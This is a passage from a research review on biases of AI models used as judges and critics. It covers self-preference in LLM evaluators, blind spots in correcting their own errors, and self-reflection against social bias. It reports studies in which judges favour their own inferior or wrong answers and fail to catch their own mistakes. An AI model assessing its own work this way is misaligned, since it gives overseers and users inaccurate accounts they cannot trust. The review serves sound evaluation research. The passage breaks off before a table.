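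*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the reference for open-ended questions, which have no answer key. Its measure, the DBG score, is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B. This was higher than the 50.0% Llama gave it but lower than the panel's 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score of −2.2 points shows no bias toward its own answers. The panel is an imperfect reference, as it agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test pairs.

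### Recognising one's own text

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. In their sense, a model recognises its text if it can pick it out, whether or not it has any concept of itself. GPT-4 distinguished its own text from text by the two other models and by people with 73.5% accuracy, but it needed two texts to compare. When it saw only one summary and had to say whether it had written it, it nearly always said no, even for its own.

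"LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" tests whether a model's ability to recognise its own summaries affects how strongly it prefers them. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to identify their own summaries raised their accuracy above 90%. Self-preference also rose, and its relationship with recognition accuracy was close to linear across the fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning on one news dataset had the same effect when the models were tested on the other.

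The researchers checked two other explanations. Fine-tuning might have improved the models' writing, which would justify rating it higher. But when judges compared summaries written after fine-tuning with those written before, they chose the newer ones only 46% of the time on average. Fine-tuning on any task might also have caused the change. To test this, the researchers trained other versions to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and two more to always answer "1" or to answer at random. These versions fell on the same line as the others.

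That last result shows that recognition and preference move together even when training targets neither, so something else may drive both, such as how decisively a model chooses between any two options. Fine-tuning for recognition did make the models' choices more confident. Panickssery and colleagues presented their results as initial evidence for a causal link.

In another test, each summary had a label naming its author. When the labels were swapped on XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labeled as their own. The swap made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, or for Llama 2 on either dataset. So labels can sway a judge, but the judges had also preferred their own text without labels, which is how most comparisons are run.

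Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was the wrong choice. In more than 6,600 of these, recognition and preference had a correlation of 0.63. They proposed making a judge's own text harder to recognise through small changes in wording, such as replacing words with synonyms. This should reduce the preference whether it comes from recognition or the judge simply likes its own choice of words without recognising them as its own.

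### Familiar wording

Wataoka and colleagues proposed that simpler cause. A judge may prefer any text that it finds familiar, and its own text is usually the most familiar. They measured familiarity by perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens, let $p_i$ be the probability the model assigns to token $i$ after reading everything before it. Then

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

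If the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Low perplexity means the model could easily have written the text. Models mostly write tokens to which they give a high probability, so their own text tends to have low perplexity.

Wataoka and colleagues grouped Chatbot Arena pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and counted how often the judge picked each one. Most of the six open models favoured the answer with lower perplexity, meaning the one more familiar to the judge, and four did so more strongly than people did. The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six models picked the more familiar answer about equally often in both groups, so authorship seemed to have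 no additional effect on their choices.

GPT-4 showed the largest bias, but Wataoka and colleagues couldn't calculate its perplexity because OpenAI doesn't release the necessary probabilities. They added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to cover stronger judges, and these also responded to perplexity more than people did. However, Chatbot Arena had no votes on the new models' own answers, so the researchers couldn't repeat the comparison between a judge's own text and other text. The evidence that authorship itself doesn't cause the bias therefore comes from small models of 2023.

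Familiarity and recognition may also be hard to separate in principle, because a model that recognizes its own text probably relies on some feature of it, and low perplexity is an obvious candidate. The difference matters mostly for choosing remedies. Hiding the author's name or the draft's history does not make the wording less familiar, because the familiarity comes from the judge's weights.

### Style, training data and family

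If familiar wording causes the bias, having a third model rewrite both answers in the same style should weaken it. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each pair of answers in either an "attractive" or a humorous style, removing it from the panel for this test. With the attractive style, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and that of Llama-3.1-70B fell from 3.3 to 1.4. With the humorous style, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fell from 8.4 to 5.9. Style accounts for a good part of the effect, at least in these models. The rest may come from content, which the rewriting was meant to preserve.

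Training data also affects the DBG score. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two models from different companies, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on the same 200,000 conversations. Llama's score fell from 10.5 points to 2.1, and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1. The companies' own chat versions, trained on different data, scored 6.1 and 7.6. Models with the same training probably write and judge more alike, which gives a judge less reason to choose one over the other. This doesn't make the judge more accurate, because two models that have learned the same bad habit will agree about it.

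The same reasoning predicts that a judge should favour models from the same developer or built from the same parts. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that take images as well as text. Twelve models each wrote captions for 4,500 images, then scored all the captions, which gave almost 1.3 million scores. The average scores went into a table with one row per caption writer and one column per judge. Rescaling each column to the same mean and spread removed differences in leniency between judges, and doing the same to the rows removed differences in quality between writers. The adjusted scores show how much more highly a given judge rates a given writer than the other judges do.

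All twelve models favoured their own captions, but preference within families was less consistent. Among the four models built on Qwen, judges favoured another model in the group in nine of the twelve possible pairings, the second-highest count for any group of four in the study. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, which had inherited parts of its training data. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also strongly favoured each other. The reason is unknown because neither company has published its training data. Related work reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges also favour models that behave like them, so preference within families may just be the most visible form of a preference for similar models.

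One caption suggests a different cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro described pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the picture. As a judge, it gave this caption a perfect score, while most of the other models scored it below their usual level. Gemini may have favored its own prose, but it seems at least as likely that it mistook the wood for beehives again when judging.

### Steering the judge

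If self-preference has its own representation inside a model, it should be possible to reduce it directly. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues tried this with activation steering in *Breaking the Mirror* (2025). Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to the activations at one layer while the model runs, without changing the weights.

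Llama-3.1-8B judged its own summaries of XSUM articles against GPT-3.5's. A panel of three other models determined which summary was better. Barzdukas and colleagues made one kind of vector by taking the difference between the average activations in biased and unbiased cases. They made a second kind by optimising a vector to turn biased choices into unbiased ones. For comparison, they also trained the judge with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which changes the weights to make preferred outputs more likely than rejected ones.

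The table shows how many of the judge's original choices each method reversed. The first row is a trivial rule, added here for comparison.

| Method | Own summary chosen, undeserved | Own summary chosen, deserved | Rival's summary chosen, correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the rival | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged vector, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
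| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimised vector, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| DPO training | 49% | 11% | 8% |

A good method would score high in the first column and low in the other two. Three of the vectors reversed 97% of the undeserved choices. But the averaged vectors also reversed most of the deserved ones, so the judge came close to always choosing the rival's summary, whatever the quality of its own. DPO corrected only half of the undeserved choices but spoiled far fewer good ones. A written warning about the bias corrected none of the undeserved choices.

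Barzdukas and colleagues concluded that self-preference is at least partly a single direction in the activations. They did find a direction that moves the judge's choice away from its own text. It is much less clear whether the model separately represents a choice as unfair, and if it doesn't, a vector can't correct the unfairness.

### When the question is too hard for the judge

All these accounts assume that the judge picks its own wrong answer because of something about that answer, such as its style or familiarity. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) questioned this assumption in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. A model gives wrong answers mostly to questions that are hard for it. When it then judges two answers to such a question, it may be close to guessing, and will often pick its own answer by chance. It might have chosen any other model's wrong answer just as readily.

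They start from a formula for the bias. Let Acc be the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better than the rival's. Let LSP be the average probability that the judge picks its own answer when it is better (legitimate self-preference), and ILSP the average probability that it does so when its answer is worse (illegitimate self-preference). Bias is the share of votes that the judge gives itself minus the share it deserves, which works out as

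$$\text{Bias}=(1-\text{Acc})\times\text{ILSP}-\text{Acc}\times(1-\text{LSP}).$$

The first term is the share of questions on which the judge wrongly votes for its own answer, and the second is the share on which it wrongly votes for the rival's. Suppose the judge's answer is better on 60 of 100 questions, so Acc is 0.6, and that LSP is 0.9 and ILSP is 0.45. The judge votes for itself on 54 of the 60 questions where its answer is better and on 18 of the 40 where it is worse. It votes for itself 72 times instead of 60, and the formula gives this excess as $0.4\times0.45-0.6\times0.1=0.12$.

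The two terms can cancel. If LSP were 0.7, the judge would withhold 18 earned votes and award itself 18 unearned ones. The bias would be zero, although the judge would be wrong on 36 of 100 questions, so Roytburg and colleagues studied ILSP instead of the overall bias.

Their control changes one of the two answers. Take a question on which the judge's answer lost to a rival's. Find a third model whose answer to that question also lost to the same rival, and have the judge compare this answer with the rival's. The question is as hard as before, but neither answer is now the judge's own. Writing $s(a,r)$ for the probability that the judge prefers answer $a$ to the rival's answer $r$, the surplus is the average of

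$$s(\text{own wrong answer},\,r)-s(\text{another model's wrong answer},\,r).$$

Suppose the judge in the example above also votes for the other models' losing answers in 16 of the 40 cases. Then favouritism isn't needed to explain 16 of its 18 votes for its own losing answers. Only the other two votes, or 5 points of the 45% ILSP, depend on the answer being its own.

### What the control removes

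Roytburg and colleagues applied this to four earlier experiments: one by Panickssery and colleagues, one by Mahbub and Feng, and the two 2025 studies that used answer keys or panels. The table shows some of the results, and its middle column is the difference between the columns on either side.

| Judge and test | Chose its own worse answer | Chose another model's worse answer | Surplus (points) | Questions |
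|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 | 2,261 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 | 324 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 210 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 | 58 |
| GPT-4, XSUM | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended requests, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The smallest Qwen model is the clearest example of the objection. It picked its own inferior answers half the time, the rate expected by chance, and picked other models' inferior answers just as often. Qwen2.5-7B had a small but real preference for its own answers. More than half of Gemma-2-9B's apparent bias remained after accounting for how often it picked other models' inferior answers.

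The study's headline figure is that the surplus was 89.6% smaller than the original ILSP, averaged over the 50 combinations of judge and test outside the news summaries. About a tenth therefore remained, although the abstract's wording could suggest that 89.6% of the self-preference survives the control. The average includes some negative surpluses, which count as falls of more than 100%. With every fall capped at 100%, it would be about 85%. Either way, most of the votes a judge gives its own inferior answers seem to be votes it would also have given to someone else's.

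The surplus averages a tenth but varies widely. Counting the news summaries, 21 of the 54 combinations had a surplus of zero or less, while 28 had a positive and statistically significant one. Chance alone would produce two or three such results in 54 tests, so the effect is real, but some judges show it much more than others.

Larger models tend to show a larger surplus, meaning that they are more inclined to pick their own inferior answer than a similar failure by another model. On MMLU, the surplus for Qwen2.5 models rose with size, from 2.8 points at 3B to 10.3 at 7B, 12.9 at 14B, 17.1 at 32B and 19.3 at 72B. Chen and colleagues had reported the opposite trend on AlpacaEval, where the DBG score fell from 41.7 points for the 0.5B model to 2.1 for the 14B one. The two findings are compatible because the DBG score can be high without any favouritism. A tiny model that guesses picks its own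 answer half the time, though that answer is rarely the better one. A large model judges better and writes fewer inferior answers, so its overall bias is low even if it favours the inferior answers it does write. In the AlpacaEval results of Roytburg and colleagues, the surplus for the 14B model was 9.2 points.

### How good is the control?

The comparison depends on the substitute answers being about as bad as the judge's own. Roytburg and colleagues checked only that both answers lost to the same rival, so one may have lost narrowly and the other badly. This could matter a great deal for summaries, but it matters less for maths with an answer key, where answers are marked either right or wrong.

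The GPT-4 row in the table is probably an example. The substitutes for GPT-4 came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1. Their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's, which would explain why GPT-4 chose them 70% of the time. The surplus of −22.8 is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 is biased against its own summaries. The same possibility also weakens the case against Panickssery and colleagues, because theirs is the experiment in which self-preference seemed to vanish completely.

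The control may instead remove too much. If a judge favours anything that resembles its own writing, it will also favour a substitute from a related model, and subtracting that preference will hide part of the bias. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by leaving out substitutes from the judge's own family, and the results barely changed. They got similar averages, with larger margins of error, when they used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, or only those from models of similar ability.

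Another of their arguments is weaker. They measured the judge's uncertainty in each comparison by the entropy of its votes, and found that it hardly depended on whose wrong answer the judge was evaluating (the correlation was 0.85). But entropy is the same whether a judge picks an answer with 30% or 70% probability, so the judge's preferences could differ greatly even when its uncertainty is equal.

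One proposed remedy is to have the judge reason at length before its verdict. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that this reduced illegitimate self-preference. With the control, however, Roytburg and colleagues found that the effect on the surplus was inconsistent, and Qwen models often showed more self-preference after reasoning. Perhaps reasoning helps a judge with hard questions in general but does little about favouritism. It may also lead the judge to repeat the steps that produced its wrong answer and reach the same conclusion.

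### Newer models

Nearly all the judges in that study were models from 2024 or earlier, and no one seems to have applied the same control to the leading models of 2026. If the surplus does grow with ability, it could be large in those models. Two recent studies do find substantial self-preference in newer models.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave judges a checklist of requirements to mark as met or not. For programming tasks and instructions such as "no commas", a program could check whether each requirement was met. They counted how often the judge wrongly passed requirements that an answer had failed. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

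On programming tasks, eight of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1. GPT-5's was 20, Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5's was 1.7. Models from the judge's own family benefited as well. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so it rarely passed any faulty code, and a few errors on its own code could push the ratio up. GPT-5 also fails mainly on hard problems, where faults are hard to find. Pombal and colleagues report that the preference remains after they control for task difficulty and judge quality, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

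The results were much weaker on simple instructions, where only two judges had a ratio significantly above 1. On medical conversations, where the reference was a panel of models, GPT-5 overrated its own performance by about 4 points, and the two Llama 4 models underrated theirs. Among the open models tested in several formats, self-preference was far stronger when the judge compared two answers side by side than when it used a checklist or scored one answer at a time. A direct comparison may help the judge recognize its own text, as it did for GPT-4 with the news summaries.

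*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them. The study measured bias as the difference between the rank a model gave its own answer and the average rank the other seven gave it. For example, if a model ranks its own answer third and the others rank it fourth on average, the bias is one place.

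All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places in the ranking. When the authors' names were shown, the bias shrank slightly, by about 0.09 places. This seems to conflict with the older idea that judges prefer answers labelled as their own, although *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels can bias judges in either direction. In simulated patient consultations, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and didn't clearly depend on conversation length.

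Random guessing can't explain these results. A judge that ranked at random would place its own answer in the middle on average, which would help weak models and hurt strong ones, but even the models that wrote the best answers moved themselves up. However, doctors did not check which answers were right, so part of the bias could come from errors that a model makes both when answering and when judging. A model that wrongly treats a certain dose as safe will approve that dose in its own answer, while models without that error will mark the answer down.

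### Does the cause matter?

A judge that approves a wrong dose does the same harm to the person who receives the answer whether it recognised its own style, favoured familiar wording or assessed the dose as correct. For that person, ILSP is the number that matters. The surplus only shows how much ILSP might fall if the judge no longer assessed its own answers.

The table above gives a rough idea of how much judges would improve if they treated their own losing answers as they treat other models' losing answers. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B would still choose the worse answer in 32.7% of cases, down from 37.6%, while Gemma-2-9B would go from 43.5% to 20.6%. Judges like Qwen2.5-7B need help with the questions themselves, so handing the comparison to another model of similar ability would change little if that model finds the same questions hard.

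Zheng and colleagues ran a small test in which GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten maths problems, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of the 20 trials, including on problems it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was judging misled it. When it first solved each problem independently and used its solution as a reference, it accepted wrong answers in only 3 trials. However, the answers came from two weaker models. If GPT-4 had been judging its own wrong answer, its reference solution might well have contained the same mistake.

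## The same mistake shown as the model's own words or as the user's

When a critic with the same weights as the producer misses a mistake, it may be prone to the same mistake, or it may have a blind spot for mistakes in its own output. Tsui (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Self-Correction Bench* by showing models identical mistakes, labeled either as their own words or as the user's. The label made a large difference, but most of the evidence comes from mistakes that the tested models hadn't made themselves.

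### One error in two places

The simplest test question is 1 + 1. In one condition, Tsui puts the words "The answer is 3" into the model's own turn and lets the model continue. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn. In Tsui's example, the model corrected the user's 3 to 2 but ended its turn without correcting its own 3. Missing knowledge can't explain why it left its own error, since it could evidently work out the sum.

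Let $P_{own}$ be the share of questions on which the model still reaches the right final answer after an error in its own turn, and $P_{user}$ the same share when the error is in the user's message. Then

$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{P_{own}}{P_{user}}.$$

On school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 1.9% of the errors in its own turn and 65.2% of the same errors in the user's message. Its blind spot score, which is one minus the ratio of these rates, was therefore $1-0.019/0.652\approx0.97$. The score is 0 if a model recovers equally often in both cases, and negative if it recovers more often from errors in its own turn.

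The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be large even when the model has little ability to correct errors. On harder maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B's blind spot was 0.89, but it recovered from only 18.1% of the user's errors. For the rest, the test can't show that the model knew enough to correct them.

Tsui used three datasets:

- **SCLI5** has 286 trivial questions whose answers are off by one or the wrong one of two options.
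- **GSM8K-SC** has 1,313 school maths problems, with a reasoning error that GPT-4.1 inserted.
- **PRM800K-SC** has 448 harder maths problems, with solutions in which a language model had made a real mistake.

The table shows the average share of correct final answers for 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. The last column comes from an experiment, described below, in which Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error.

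| Dataset | Error in the model's turn | Same error in the user's message | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%, but models differed widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn and Qwen3-14B only 0.4%. On tests of logical deduction and of tracking objects as they change places, four of the models had an average blind spot of 62.8%.

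This test requires the user to write the beginning of the model's turn, which few closed models allow. Tsui could test two from Anthropic. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 did worst on the easiest questions, where it corrected 99.7% of the errors shown as the user's and 42.7% of those shown as its own.

### The label or the occasion to reply?

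The two conditions differ in where the mistake appears in the conversation as well as in who seems to have made it. A model is expected to reply to a user's message, but it can end its own turn once that turn contains a finished answer. Tsui acknowledges that this design can't separate the effect of role from that of position. The blind spot test therefore measures whether a model corrects itself unasked, whereas a critic in a reflection loop is explicitly asked to look for faults.

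Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) included such a request in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They planted a wrong claim in a model's reasoning and always asked the model to audit that reasoning. In some conditions they also repeated the claim, word for word, as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in a stored memory. The model succeeded only if it named the wrong claim and rejected it.

Llama-3.3-70B never did this on maths problems when given the request alone. It did so in 60% of cases when the claim reappeared as a user's message and in 87% when it reappeared as a memory. At least one of the new labels led to a statistically significant improvement in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, though each combination had only 30 problems.

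Repeating the claim inside the model's reasoning added only 6.7 points, so repetition alone doesn't explain the gain. For Qwen2.5-72B, the success rate was 16.7% with the request alone, between 33% and 40% when brackets or neutral tags set the repeated claim apart, and 70% when the claim appeared as a memory, so the role explains only part of the gain. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model can check a claim in its own reasoning but hasn't learned to treat it as something separate that it can reject.

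The labels made no clear difference to the final answers, since the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. This result matters less for a critic, whose job is to report errors. A critic that solves the problem correctly but doesn't mention the draft's error gives the reviser no feedback to use.

### Too few corrections in the training data

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples used in fine-tuning. People who write or rate model answers prefer polished ones, so these examples rarely contain a mistake followed by its correction. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in eight datasets. In five ordinary fine-tuning sets, the median example contained none, and 95% of examples contained at most one. In two large sets of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170, but a third set of reasoning text, s1K-1.1, had a median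 of zero.

To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the large reasoning datasets. The average blind spot fell by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of correction rather than more maths.

Part of that fall in the blind spot comes from a smaller denominator, which is the rate of recovery from the user's errors. On the school maths problems, this rate fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, while recovery from the model's own errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Both changes make the blind spot smaller. The same happened on the trivial questions.

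Reasoning models had a small blind spot or even a negative one. Qwen3-14B gives the cleanest comparison because the same weights can run with reasoning on or off. It recovered from 84.3% of the errors in its own turn with reasoning on and 11.7% with it off. But reasoning doesn't protect models completely. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), most of the open reasoning models tested lost between 3.7% and 11.4% in accuracy when their reasoning began with a wrong step presented as their own.

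*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines where models get the habit of writing "wait". Among models whose base models hardly used the word, 13 of 14 fine-tuned on reasoning text picked up the habit, but only 1 of 18 trained by reinforcement learning alone did. This supports Tsui's emphasis on training examples but fits less well with Tsui's suggestion that reinforcement learning based on right answers also supplies the missing corrections. The 18 models trained by reinforcement learning still gained a median of 42.9 points on a maths test, so a model can improve greatly without picking up the habit.

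### What "Wait" does

If models are able to correct their own errors but tend not to, a small change to the text might be enough to make them do so. Tsui added the single word "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn and let the model continue. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. An objection is likely to follow such a word, and the model could evidently supply a correct one.

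That is good evidence that the knowledge was there. It is much weaker evidence that adding "Wait" would improve a system in use, because every answer in the three datasets is wrong, and a model that rejected whatever came before would do well. In 142 of the 286 trivial questions, the model must pick the larger or smaller of two numbers, so rejecting the given answer leaves only the right one.

In real use, most drafts may be right, so false alarms matter. Kou and colleagues measured them in OLMo-3, an open model, by having it continue solutions with and without a planted arithmetic error. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" soon after 73.7% of the errors, up from 47.1%, and soon after 25.4% of the correct steps, up from 19.9%. A false alarm does little harm if the model rechecks the step and keeps it, but in earlier experiments on self-correction, models often replaced right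 answers when they revised.

### A direction for the role

Tsui also looked for the difference between the two conditions inside the models, using activation steering, which Barzdukas and colleagues applied to self-preference. The steering vector was the difference between the two conditions' average activations at the last token of each error. While the model processed an error in its own turn, Tsui used this vector to shift its activations towards those of the "user's message" condition.

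With Llama-3.1-8B, this raised recovery on the school maths problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. Applying the vector more strongly raised recovery to 31.4%, still less than half of the 65.2% for errors in the user's message. At that strength, the model sometimes started a new turn before correcting the error, as if its earlier text had come from a user. The vector came from the school maths problems but also worked on the harder ones, and it had a similar effect in Qwen2.5-7B.

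So these two small models represent the role, and the representation affects whether they correct an error. Other factors matter too, because adding "Wait" improved correction more than steering did but hardly moved the activations along this direction. The direction could represent the end of a turn as much as the speaker's identity, since the two always changed together.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical theory of the blind spot, but the theory contradicts itself. It uses a number $\rho$ that describes how far an error grows as the model generates text. In the theory, a blind spot exists exactly when $\rho\geq1$, and a word such as "Wait" removes it when the strength of the word's effect exceeds $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$. But this threshold is zero or negative whenever $\rho\geq1$, so almost any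 word should work. To reproduce Tsui's result for "Wait", Petrova and Vejsiu set $\rho$ to 0.95, where the theory predicts no blind spot.

### Errors the models made themselves

Planted errors and natural errors tend to occur on different questions. Suppose a model can solve 90 of 100 problems. If an experimenter plants an error in all 100, the model knows enough to correct about 90 of them. If the experimenter collects the model's own errors, they come only from the 10 problems it couldn't solve. Showing it those errors as someone else's may do very little to help it correct them.

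Tsui ran this on-policy test on three small models, giving each its own wrong answers as part of a user's message. The models reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the questions. The table compares their results on maths errors, all presented as the user's. The last two columns come from ProcessBench, a collection of model-written maths solutions.

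| Model | Errors from another model (PRM800K-SC) | Own errors (ProcessBench) | Own errors, without the two olympiad-level sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 65.8% | 6.1% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.6% | 6.4% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.1% | 9.9% | 12.4% |

Qwen2.5-7B corrected more than half of the errors in the first column and about one in sixteen of its own, though the comparison is rough because the problems differ in difficulty. At the rates Tsui found, a producer that gets 80 of 100 questions right would correct one or two of its 20 wrong answers if they were presented as a user's.

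Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. It may be too low partly because only a right final answer counted. A reply that pointed out the error without fixing it would have failed, though a critic that did only that could still be useful. The figure may also be too high, because a model that tries a question again sometimes gets it right by luck, and Tsui didn't measure how often these models would have got it right on a second try without seeing their old answers.

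Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar contrast in reasoning models. They planted an arithmetic error in the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models on school maths problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, the reasoning ended in a wrong result but the final answer was right. When the models reached a wrong result without a planted error, the final answer was right in only about 7% to 11% of cases, calculated from the shares Phan and colleagues report.

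They conclude that the models have a hidden ability to criticise, which natural errors don't activate. The choice of questions may be a simpler explanation. The largest of the three models solves about 94% of these problems on its own, so most of the planted errors were in problems it could solve.

### Is the remainder missing knowledge?

At least 89% of the natural errors in Tsui's test remained uncorrected after the label changed. Missing knowledge would explain this well, since neither a new label nor a new conversation can supply it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes that a new conversation removes the blind spot by making the draft look like outside material, but that would help only with errors the model can recognise.

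The best evidence for shared errors comes from questions about medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer such questions and then judge their own answers in new conversations. The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. To check whether seeing a plausible answer had misled them, Jin and colleagues also had them answer the questions again without it. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it. Some matches would occur by chance on questions with few possible answers, but hiding the first answer clearly didn't remove most of the errors.

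Each model also judged wrong answers from all six models without being told which model wrote each one. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it, after adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. Role labels can't explain this difference, because the judge saw every answer in the same format. The judges may have repeated their own mistakes or preferred their own wording.

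Errors in very hard maths can be difficult for any critic to spot. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble finding errors in its own solutions. But GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's solutions, so the errors in them may have been subtle.

Some natural errors occur because the model answers before working through the problem, not because it lacks the knowledge. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that need several steps of working, such as whether 9677 is prime. The models usually began with "yes" or "no" and then justified that answer. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factors, although that product is 9685. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly said no. In new conversations, ChatGPT identified 67%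 of its false claims as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87%.

These rates are far above Tsui's, and the task explains much of the difference. The model only had to identify a false claim about one simple fact, without solving the original problem. Such errors are also the easiest to prevent. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to think step by step before answering, the errors disappeared on one of the three sets of questions and became much rarer on the others. Models that reason before they answer probably make fewer hasty errors, so a larger share of their remaining errors would be ones the same model can't detect. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) offers a related hypothesis, that stronger models make "deeper" errors that are harder for them to correct.

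Errors that persist under a new label may not all come from missing knowledge. Jin and colleagues also took cases where a model had accepted an answer that disagreed with its second attempt, and asked it to name the smallest visible detail that would decide between the two. The same model then looked for that detail in a new conversation that included neither answer. This reversed 23.9% of all the wrong acceptances, but also 12.1% of the right ones. The weights were the same throughout, so for some of these errors the model could detect the relevant evidence but hadn't used it when asked whether the whole answer was correct.

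Asking a model a better question about its work may now matter more than reminding it to check. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten models working as agents on a computer's command line. The agents started to check their finished work in 99.5% of cases, but they missed many errors and repaired only about half of those they found.

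## Reflection aimed at social, political and judging biases

A model that misses its own arithmetic mistakes may still detect stereotypes in its own text, especially if prompted to look for them. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) found that instructing models not to be biased, without having them review a draft, strongly reduced stereotyped answers. The effect appeared at about 22 billion weights and grew with model size and with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences determine the reward. Later studies asked models to look for bias in an answer or verdict they had already given, and some report large improvements.

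### Asking a model whether its answer is slanted

In *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral*, Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.2-3B on three kinds of answer: descriptions of someone at work, political answers (half partisan, half moderate), and English translations of French sentences (about half of them offensive). The descriptions counted as gender-biased if they needlessly used "he" or "she".

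With its best prompt for each task, GPT-4o-mini caught 77.0% of the gender-biased answers, all of the partisan ones and 75.8% of the offensive translations. It correctly passed 94.3%, 87.7% and 97.8% of the acceptable answers. The models only chose between two labels, or between refusing and repeating the answer, so they didn't rewrite anything, although Liu and colleagues describe the catches as reductions in bias. The practical effect depends on what happens to flagged drafts. If 100 of 1,000 drafts were partisan, a critic with these rates would flag all 100 and also about 111 of the 900 moderate ones.

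The wording of the question made a large difference. For each model, the table shows the share of partisan answers it caught and then the share of moderate answers it passed.

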